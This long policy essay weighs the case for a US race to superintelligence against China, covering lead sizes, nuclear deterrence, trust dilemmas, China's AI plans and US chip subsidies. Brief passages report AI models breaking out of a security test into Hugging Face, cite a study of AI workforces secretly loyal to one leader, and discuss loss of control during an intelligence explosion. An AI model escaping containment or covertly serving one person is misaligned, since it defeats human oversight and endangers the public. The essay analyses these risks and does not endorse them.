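The size of a developer's lead depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose an American developer builds a system that can do AI research, and a Chinese developer builds its equal six months later. If the system makes research *k* times as fast, the American developer completes 6 × *k* months' worth of ordinary research during those six months. The Chinese developer, working without such a system, completes six months' worth and reaches the point where the American one began. The gap is then 6 × *k* months of ordinary progress.

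If AI doubles the speed of research, the gap is one year. If AI speeds research tenfold, it is five years. A longer head start multiplies in the same way:

| Head start | Gap if research goes twice as fast | Gap if research goes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

A two-year lead at tenfold speed produces the 20-year gap of the Gulf War, so Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of "a year or two or three" is at least consistent with his comparison. A six-month lead would need a fortyfold speed-up for the same gap. He still thinks a lead of months could suffice if AI systems improve one another very quickly, because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

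The lead has not grown in calendar time, though. Once the Chinese developer has the same speed-up, it needs only six months to reach the point where its American rival stood when the Chinese speed-up began. For the delay to grow, the leader must also stay faster. If a shortage of chips held the Chinese developer to a fivefold speed-up while the American one enjoyed tenfold, the Chinese developer would need 12 months to repeat what the American one did in six, and it would fall a year behind. This is the compounding that Anthropic has in mind. Stealing a copy of the leader's model in the third month would erase most of the lead at once, so Aschenbrenner regards security at the American laboratories as the most urgent task.

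These are also years of research, not years of equipment in service. Suppose a weapon needs one year of design and four years of testing, manufacturing and training. Designing it ten times faster shortens the project from five years to 4.1. Fielding a generation of new weapons within a six-month window would require AI to speed up manufacturing and testing almost as much as design, and someone would first have to build the robots to do it.

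Controlling a rival requires still more. The leader has to recognise that its lead is large enough and will last long enough, and be willing to use or threaten force based on that judgement. Its own system has to obey it. The rival must fail to copy or counter the system, and must not attack while it still can. These conditions are linked, since a system capable enough to meet one would probably help with others. Even so, a great deal has to go right in six months, and against China or Russia the leader must also overcome a nuclear arsenal.

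### The nuclear obstacle

To dominate a nuclear power, a country needs either a first strike that destroys every weapon the other side could fire back or a defence that stops nearly all of them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide both. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived.

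Fearon doubts that AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, could do either reliably. A first strike would have to eliminate submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. However intelligent the AI, the attacker could not estimate its chances with much confidence. The defender also has cheap ways to make a strike harder, such as decoys, random movements and command systems with no connection to outside networks. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A perfect missile shield would encourage enemies to deliver bombs by other means, including smuggling. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently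 in part because it worried about American missile defences.

North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy beside that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous, and the enormous American advantage in everything else has not persuaded it to give them up. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a much richer opponent. On this account, even spectacular growth or excellent conventional weapons would not let the United States dictate terms to China on anything China considers vital.

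Fearon's case has gaps. Some of his countermeasures, such as moving a submarine fleet or redesigning a command network, could take years that a fast-moving rival would not allow. He admits that a system able to manipulate people's minds at will would defeat all his defences, though he thinks such a power fanciful. His argument is also stronger for nuclear states than for places without nuclear weapons. For example, AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces in the opening days of an attack on Taiwan, and a temporary lead might be enough.

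Aschenbrenner can also answer that superintelligence would find methods no one has thought of. That could be true, but no one can test it, and it would support any claim about what superintelligence can do equally well. Fearon likens such reasoning to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. A policy that risks war needs a mechanism that experts can examine, and nobody has supplied one for disarming a well-prepared nuclear power.

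So premise 2 is credible in a weaker form than the argument requires. The first country to build superintelligence would probably gain a large advantage in research and hacking, and perhaps in conventional war, for as long as its lead lasted. The evidence does not show that this advantage would last or be decisive against a nuclear rival. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* similarly concludes that neither country is likely to sustain a lead big enough to spread its values around the world unchallenged.

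### Would an American win be better?

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and soldiers and police officers can refuse, desert or join a revolt. The case for premise 4 is that powerful AI could remove this check. Anthropic makes this argument and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Aschenbrenner goes further and imagines a robotic army and police force that obey one leader perfectly, with AI systems assessing every citizen for signs of dissent. In this scenario, no coup or uprising could remove the leader, whereas past dictatorships eventually ended.

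An American president or the head of an AI company with the same machinery would no longer need anyone's consent either. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence gives a state a decisive advantage over other states, it must also give the few people who control it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, making a coup much easier. Fearon cites a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how leaders might seize power with an AI workforce loyal, perhaps secretly, to one person. He concludes that racing for godlike powers would make little sense, because no system of accountability could be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

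An American winner would probably be easier to restrain than a Chinese one, because the United States has contested elections, independent courts, state governments with real powers and several competing developers. Xi Jinping faces no comparable limits. Private ownership of the best models makes this advantage less certain, since Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes laboratories that increasingly rival nation-states in power and reach. But several such companies can compete with one another and answer to courts. If the only choice were between the two governments as they are now, premise 4 would be plausible.

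A race could weaken the institutions that make the American government preferable. A crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would concentrate the work in fewer hands, hide it from the public, and leave Congress little time to decide who may give the system orders. Small Wars Journal, which otherwise emphasises the rewards of winning, warns that a country can slide into authoritarianism under another name when national security concerns coincide with easy collection of information on citizens. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence compatible with democracy would need to refuse unlawful orders, as a good soldier would. Designing such a system is partly a problem of law and political philosophy, which a race leaves little time to work through.

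Premise 4 is also in tension with premise 2, because it is difficult to hold at full strength both that winning matters enormously and that the winner would remain accountable. If superintelligence is powerful enough to overcome every foreign army, it is hard to see how a court could restrain the person in charge of it. If it is less powerful, American institutions would probably survive an American win, but the United States would probably also survive a Chinese one.

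Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right and so trusts competition and the correction of mistakes. That is an excellent reason to fear a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence, but it applies nearly as well to an American one. He is aware of this danger, but his only answer is the hope that Americans will resist the temptation and follow the wisdom of their constitution's framers. The comparison in premise 4 also omits every future in which nobody wins, either because the rivals hold back or because several countries reach similar systems at about the same time.

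### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman use the assumptions behind the case for racing to argue against racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. From these assumptions they derive the domestic threat to democracy and two further dangers.

One risk is war. If China believed that an American project was about to make its nuclear deterrent worthless, it would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict limited. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could still win. But if China did not understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. Secrecy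 is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. China would think it could still win only if the race were close, and a close race leaves no safety margin. Good security does not help much, because a rival that can't catch up by theft has more reason to use force.

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on an American proposal to consider attacking Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

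The other danger is loss of control. For a lead to become decisive before rivals respond, AI has to improve extremely quickly. Researchers would then have the least time to learn how to control it, when they were under the most competitive pressure to hurry. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat every army would be the worst possible one to lose control of, though they take no position on how likely that loss is.

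They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs give each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, using a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

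The result depends on the payoffs. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's fears would say that being the only one to hold back is a catastrophe. If that outcome scores −100 instead of 0, a country needs to be about 93% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If winning alone is worth 12, which is more than mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and racing is always better. The paper includes an example of its own that favours racing. A government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government does not. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build.

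Aschenbrenner replies that mutual restraint would not last. During the Cold War the superpowers could safely limit their arsenals, because each kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly adding a few more. But if a few months' lead on superintelligence is decisive, a country could win by cheating. He would rather the United States built a lead of about two years and then, once its victory was clear, offered China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation. Katzke and Futerman respond that inspections only have to be good enough to keep trust above the critical level, and that the largest data centres are hard to hide. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less compute.

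The difficulty with Aschenbrenner's plan is the period before the deal. He needs a comfortable American lead for safety, but that lead would also give China the most reason to strike. He acknowledges in a footnote that the incentive to disable enemy clusters would be large. Beijing would also have to trust a promise it would soon be unable to enforce. Kreps, in the RAND collection, suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because governments are most likely to misjudge one another during the long period of uncertainty before AGI. Brundage argues in the same volume that speed itself causes the danger because it encourages developers and states to neglect safety and security.

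A better reply is to give up decisive advantage as the goal. If the United States wants only a lead of a year or two, and Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, China has much less reason to start a war over it. Anthropic's paper mostly takes this position, so the trap barely applies to it. But the more modest goal justifies less. It can justify guarding model weights and restricting some chip sales, but not accepting a serious risk of war or lost control to arrive first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, move further from racing. They want the United States to concentrate on resilience and on countering AI-enabled attacks, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course the technology took.

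Karl Mueller, also writing in the RAND collection, argues that the risk of an attack depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, even if they are wrong. *Against Aschenbrenner* accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the danger he describes, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of race rhetoric in general. The trust dilemma supports both complaints, because each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

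## Whether China is running the same race

The third premise of the case for racing is that a rival will build superintelligence if the United States does not. American officials have mostly asserted this or, like Michael Kuiken of the China commission, advised assuming it. But China publishes its plans, some of its spending and many of its models, so outsiders can check the premise against that evidence.

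A government racing to superintelligence would leave traces. It would have to state the goal, at least to the officials responsible for reaching it. Its spending would be comparable to its rival's, and it would give one or two developers a large share of the country's best chips. Its companies would prioritize building more capable models over gaining customers and making profits. It would probably also hide the most important work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were building an atomic bomb because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from their journals.

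Each of these signs can have innocent explanations, but concentrated computing power has the fewest. A government that mainly wanted AI in factories and hospitals would have little reason to give most of its chips to one laboratory.

### Stated goals

According to OECD's *NATIONAL NEW GENERATION AI PLAN*, the State Council's 2017 plan aimed for China to keep pace with its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, with related industries worth ten times as much. DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy* lists the plan's principles, which included using the socialist system to concentrate resources on major projects, as a crash programme does. But they also included letting the market lead and sharing work openly, which a crash programme would avoid.

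Whether the plan also aimed at AGI depends partly on a translation. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, argues that it did, because the plan lists "general artificial intelligence" among its research topics. The Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which is useful for many tasks without matching people at most of them. Either way, the plan's targets with deadlines concern China's standing and the value of its industry.

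China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" programme in August 2025, a month after Trump promised global dominance in his AI Action Plan. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 American Affairs essay on Chinese industrial policy, found that the programme mentioned neither competition nor the United States. The State Council wanted AI to reach 70% integration in six areas of the economy and public life by 2027, and 90% by 2030.

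The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that this is less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, considered the phrase the plan's most novel addition on AI, but noted in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that "exploring pathways" implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one route. An English translation by Euclera also contains a less noticed promise, under brain science rather than AI, to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Chinese planners are therefore backing more than one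 line of research towards general intelligence, but they have not announced a date for AGI.

MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China pledged "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI and other technologies. In Euclera's translation, the passage on such measures lists integrated circuits, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears in the next section, on frontier research. The urgency is about China's dependence on foreign suppliers, which extends to AI chips but is much broader than AI.

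In November 2026, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no unified national AI law and that the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, wanted to speed up work on one. Zhou Yifei's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reported that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, also promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The agency would press developers to disclose risks and report incidents, and would support "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test products under supervision with more room for error. Wang wanted practical use to drive innovation, starting with work such as mining and disaster relief, according to Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系* (2026). Three weeks later, China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular uses such as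 smart cities and manufacturing (Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026).

China could still be racing despite its safety rules, since Beijing could exempt a favoured laboratory from them. Countries also compete to set technical standards, because a country's exporters gain an advantage when others adopt its rules. But that is a contest for customers and influence, much closer to David Sacks's idea of winning than to Leopold Aschenbrenner's.

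### Money, chips and secrecy

Chinese governments spend heavily on AI but spread the money thinly. American Affairs describes a national investment fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), to which provinces are expected to add their own money. The state-controlled Bank of China has announced plans for 1 trillion yuan of funding across the whole supply chain. Cities issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60% of the cost of renting computing power. Most are worth $140,000 to $200,000, which helps a start-up but would cover little of the cost of training a frontier model. Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, pays a company 1 million yuan for making its model open source and 5 million yuan for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry, which suggests that its priority is industrial use rather than superintelligence.

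Companies spend the largest sums, and American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. In his April testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) put Alibaba's planned AI investment at more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Part of the gap reflects what Chinese companies can afford and which chips they can buy, so it is better evidence about whether they can race than whether they want to.

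China's computing power is also dispersed. Since 2022 a national programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" has sent work from the coastal cities to eight planned hubs, several in poorer provinces with cheap electricity. One of these provinces, Guizhou, has more than 50 data centres. American Affairs estimates that together they have the AI computing power of about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of what xAI controls at a single site in Memphis. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. He was complaining about waste and duplication, and did not propose giving the chips to one developer instead.

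This could change. The Five-Year Plan calls for a national platform to monitor and schedule computing power, with common standards for pooling it. Such a system might one day let Beijing direct many data centres to one project, although splitting a single training run between distant sites is difficult.

China's AI researchers also still publish their work, unlike the physicists whose silence alerted Flyorov. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish the weights of leading models. Derek Thompson (2026) reports in *How China Thinks About AI* that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human help. Chinese companies also rent data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, where a state secret would be harder to keep.

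Outsiders know less about China's military. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, with more use of AI and autonomous weapons. A government can want these things without pursuing superintelligence. China could have a secret project to build superintelligence, but with current methods its data centres would be hard to hide.

### Three outlooks on AGI

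Chinese developers and officials disagree about where AI is heading. American Affairs identifies three outlooks. The first, familiar to AI developers in San Francisco, is that scaling up language models can lead to AGI. The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu say their mission is to reach AGI this way. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, shares the goal of AGI, according to a leaked transcript, cited by Thompson, of a private investor meeting in May 2026.

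Advocates of embodied AI tend to doubt that larger language models will be enough to reach AGI, and expect it to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. These machines need not resemble people. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists drones, autonomous vehicles and four-legged robots among their possible forms. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists lean towards this slower route, while Americans more often imagine software rapidly improving itself. She suspects that each side's vision reflects what it already has, which is plentiful chips in America and a strong manufacturing base in China. If she is right, each country is poorly placed to recognise what the other is building.

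The third outlook, which American Affairs considers perhaps the most influential in policy, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist and investor, set it out in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He argued that once researchers have made the basic breakthrough, the advantage passes to the many engineers who find uses for it. He thought AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. Lee was writing four years before ChatGPT, and the essay warns against assuming that Beijing shares his timetable. In the essay's judgement, the central government has not yet chosen between the three outlooks and is supporting all of them.

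### The races China is running

Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He described several other races, which he had first described a month earlier in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. One is for efficiency, and Chinese developers pursue it by building models that use only some of their parameters for each word and by storing the parameters as less precise numbers to save memory. Another is for adoption, which they pursue by giving models away. A third is for embodied AI, or AI in physical products. The robot maker Unitree said it had produced more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and embodied AI is a priority for a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

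China is also trying to make its own chips, an effort that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Chinese factories still struggle to make the most advanced chips in large numbers, and Chan expects Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's in performance.

Chan and American Affairs both doubt that China is sprinting to AGI, but they do not use that doubt to argue for American restraint. Both recommend ways for the United States to win.

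But some of these races would look the same if China were also racing to AGI. A company that wanted superintelligence and could not get enough chips would also work on efficiency. Companies may build robots as products or, if they believe in embodied AI, as a route to AGI. Adoption is the clearest alternative to a race to AGI, because chips being used to serve customers are not training the next model.

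### Application, concealment or a change of course

Most of the published record fits a government that wants useful AI and its own supply of chips. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the tone of the Five-Year Plan "remarkably subdued" at a time when Chinese developers had built seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models. Still, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI is by far the technology China's leaders care about most. He thinks they value it for what it can do for other industries, whereas Americans ask whether every new result means AGI is close.

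The leadership might also be hiding a larger ambition, because announcing an AGI project would invite tighter American restrictions. But local officials win promotion by meeting goals set in central plans, and they can't compete to meet a secret one. A secret programme would have to do without this system of incentives, which has built much of China's AI industry. A small hidden programme is therefore quite possible, but a national one is unlikely. A small programme might be enough if someone found a way to build superintelligence with far less computing power.

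Alternatively, China might want to race but lack the chips. Chan himself lists the shortage among the reasons for China's different course, and the Jamestown analysis argues that Beijing is combining AGI and adoption in one strategy. If that is right, a large supply of good chips could turn the several races into one. But officials' spending suggests other priorities. The city of Beijing refunds 40% of the cost of computing on Chinese chips but only 30% on foreign ones. A government in a hurry would subsidise whichever chips were faster, so officials may be accepting slower chips now to secure a supply that no foreign government could cut off.

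The evidence for a change of course is recent and comes mainly from companies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another of Thompson's interviewees, thinks Chinese firms are more committed to AGI and self-improving AI than most observers believe. He says they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to hard safety problems. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

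So the premise is about half right. Several Chinese companies would build AGI if they could, whatever the United States did. Nothing public shows the Chinese government making an all-out effort to build superintelligence, and its use of money and chips suggests it is not.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning about losing control of AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, and that some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The journal's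 website repeated the passage 11 days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the wording was probably deliberate.

The idea had appeared in official sources for months. In July, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on the same website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong Yan was writing after OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and blamed the incident on America's preference for markets over safety. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a Chinese government safety framework also warns of a possible "self-accelerating trend" in AI.

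The survival warning is a single sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and poor countries' lack of computing power. Qing Yuan calls for safety limits and human control but not for a slower pace. The essay recommends that countries first cooperate on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health.

The essay could be a sign that China will race or that it will hold back. A government that thinks superintelligence might kill everyone has good reason not to rush. But if it takes an intelligence explosion seriously, it has also accepted the idea that led some of Biden's officials to see AGI as a decisive prize. Aschenbrenner expected China to make its all-out effort once its leaders accepted that idea. The essay alone can't show which lesson they have drawn, and their next decisions about money and chips will be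 better evidence.

### How the race could make itself true

Even if China is not racing to superintelligence now, American fear of a race could start one. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. One state takes precautions, another feels less safe and does the same, and both end up worse off although neither wanted a conflict. With AI, Washington fears a Chinese lead, so it restricts chips and supports its own developers. Beijing sees this as an attempt to hold China back and increases its own effort. Washington then treats that effort as proof that the race was real all along and expands its own measures.

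Chinese writers see American precautions as threats. Qing Yuan blames repeated unilateral export controls for the loss of trust between the major powers, and says this has made it harder to cooperate on military AI and risk assessment. According to Thorbecke, Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, says the United States treats AI as a tool of national security and is using a $500 billion data centre project to consolidate its advantage, while China shares its technology with the world. American officials describe their own country just as favourably.

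The United States and China both want to be first as well as safe, so their rivalry is more than a misunderstanding or a pure security dilemma, in which two states want only safety. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan said that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, so Beijing was right to think that American policy aimed to keep it behind. China had announced its wish to lead the world five years before Biden's chip controls.

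China's response in chips is well documented. Chan says China's programme sped up because of two sets of American restrictions, one under Trump's first administration and one under Biden. China had already announced in 2014 that it wanted to be a leader in every major part of the industry by 2030, but the restrictions made self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain and pushed Chinese AI developers to work with Chinese chipmakers.

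Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is a small example of the whole cycle. Chan describes it as one way for Chinese laboratories to cope with a shortage of computing power that American controls contribute to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have accused Chinese developers of distilling on a large scale, and American companies are now sharing information to stop them. The hearing at which Chan testified was called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The shortage can't be the only reason for distillation, because copying a better model is cheap and tempting for any company that is behind.

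Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the same pressure in a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026). He expects AI to take over the work he is best at, but he carries on because he thinks other companies would build the models anyway: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He also does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. This is one person's account, and commercial competition could have put him in this position without government involvement.

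In July 2025 the White House announced a race for global dominance in AI. A month later Beijing published its next major plan, AI Plus, which set targets for adopting AI. This is the best test so far of whether Beijing is matching Washington's goals on superintelligence, and it suggests that Beijing is not. The spiral has therefore helped to produce a race in chips and a good deal of distrust, but no visible Chinese race to superintelligence.

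Confirming that the race framing was self-fulfilling would require evidence that Beijing changed course because of an American move. The change itself should be visible, as money would shift from adoption to training, one laboratory would receive chips that others wanted, and DeepSeek might stop publishing its best work. The cause would be harder to establish, because China might make the same change after a breakthrough of its own or once its factories had produced enough chips. The strongest evidence would be internal documents or officials' later accounts that cited American plans as the reason. If Washington relaxed some restrictions and China's crash effort in that area eased, fear had probably been driving it, whereas ambition would better explain an effort that continued at the same speed.

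## How the US government helps build frontier AI

The federal government has used the possibility that China is racing to superintelligence to justify helping American companies. It subsidises chip factories, owns part of Intel, speeds up permits for data centres, runs an AI programme for scientists, buys finished models and lets companies deduct the cost of equipment early. The companies still pay for nearly all the computing power for frontier models and decide how to use it.

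### Chip factories

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 has the firmest legal basis of these measures, because Congress designed the programme and approved the money for it. The act provided $39 billion for chip factories and $11 billion for research. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of a chip plant, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. Companies that take the grants may not substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. Rivalry with China was one of the main arguments for the act. But the act passed a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and its supporters talked more about dependence on Taiwan and a shortage of chips for cars than about AGI.

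The CHIPS Act has brought some advanced production to the United States. TSMC won $6.6 billion in grants for its plants in Arizona, and in October 2025 it and Nvidia showed the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so a blockade of the island would have cut off the supply of finished chips.

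Much of the money is only loosely connected to AI. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) describes final awards to four firms for research on power semiconductors, which control the flow of electricity in cars and factory machines as well as in data centres.

### The stake in Intel

By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion in CHIPS Act grants. The government had promised another $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme that supplies chips to the military. Intel announced that the Trump administration would instead use the unpaid $8.9 billion to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company. Commenting on the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration was committed to "reinforcing our country's dominance in artificial intelligence".

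The shares give the government very little control. It has no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also gave up its right to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion or share in the profits from it. In effect, the administration dropped conditions on a factory subsidy in return for a financial investment.

According to court documents first reported by WIRED and described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". A summary for Intel's directors said Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but warned that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, and the board approved the deal two days later. Richard Paisner,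 a shareholder who is suing the board and the department, alleges that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

The government's stake in Intel has done well, but its value has swung widely. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued it at about $61 billion in June and $24 billion in early November. The November figure is still 2.7 times what the government put in. Whether Intel becomes a second source of the most advanced chips is a better test of industrial policy than its share price, and to become one it needs large outside customers.

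CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that the Intel deal reflects a preference for picking winning firms over winning sectors, which could limit competition and misdirect capital. Chinese governments more often subsidise a whole sector and let companies compete within it. That approach also has drawbacks, such as the one-third fall in profits in China's electric car industry between 2017 and 2024.

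### More stakes, and some loans

The Intel deal became a model for later ones. Hillman (2026), in *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion by the end of July 2026 in which a federal agency took a stake or something close to one, 24 of them involving the Commerce Department. By late October the total had reached 43 deals and about $30 billion, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Many of the companies involved have little to do with AI. Some mine critical minerals, and one is competing for Venezuelan oil.

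A few of the deals do concern AI hardware. In July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million from the CHIPS Act's research budget. Electronics360 (2026) lists up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to develop links that carry data as light, $245 million for Kepler Compute's AI memory and $140 million for Multibeam's work on packaging. These technologies matter because AI chips sit idle much of the time until data arrives from memory or other chips. The department's standards agency, NIST, said the research would help American industry "scale complex AI workloads", and it required a minority stake in return for the money. In May it had set the same condition on funding for quantum computing companies, including up to $100 million for Rigetti (NIST, 2026).

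The law may not support the government's equity stakes in companies. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, said Congress never meant the government to take a major stake in Intel or any other large company (Nazzaro 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). The stakes are also hard to track because they appear in no budget document and no watchdog oversees them (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*).

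Federal loans have gone mainly to power companies. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power. In February 2026 the department announced loans of $26.5 billion to two utilities owned by Southern Company. Both utilities expect much of their growth in demand to come from data centres. Unlike a grant, a loan costs taxpayers little if the borrower repays it.

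### Permits, land and power

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is a list of recommendations with no legal force of its own. It says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and concludes that "America's path to AI dominance depends on changing this troubling trend."

Most of the plan's construction measures concern permission to build, and the American Public Power Association lists several of them. The government would extend FAST-41, which coordinates federal permits for large projects, to all eligible data centres and the power projects that serve them. It would also explore a nationwide Clean Water Act permit that would let developers whose sites met standard terms start building without first notifying the government. Agencies would open federal land to data centres and their power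 plants. Many of these measures needed further rules before they could take effect, as E&E News' *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid* noted at the time.

Trump put part of the plan into practice the same day with an executive order. The order directed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permits for data centre projects costing at least $500 million, TechTarget reported. It also directed the Commerce Department to offer such projects financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

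Trump's order replaced one Biden had signed six months earlier, the White House's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). Biden had also offered federal land for large data centres, but he required developers to bring clean power and pay the full cost. Trump's order still offers the land but drops the climate conditions.

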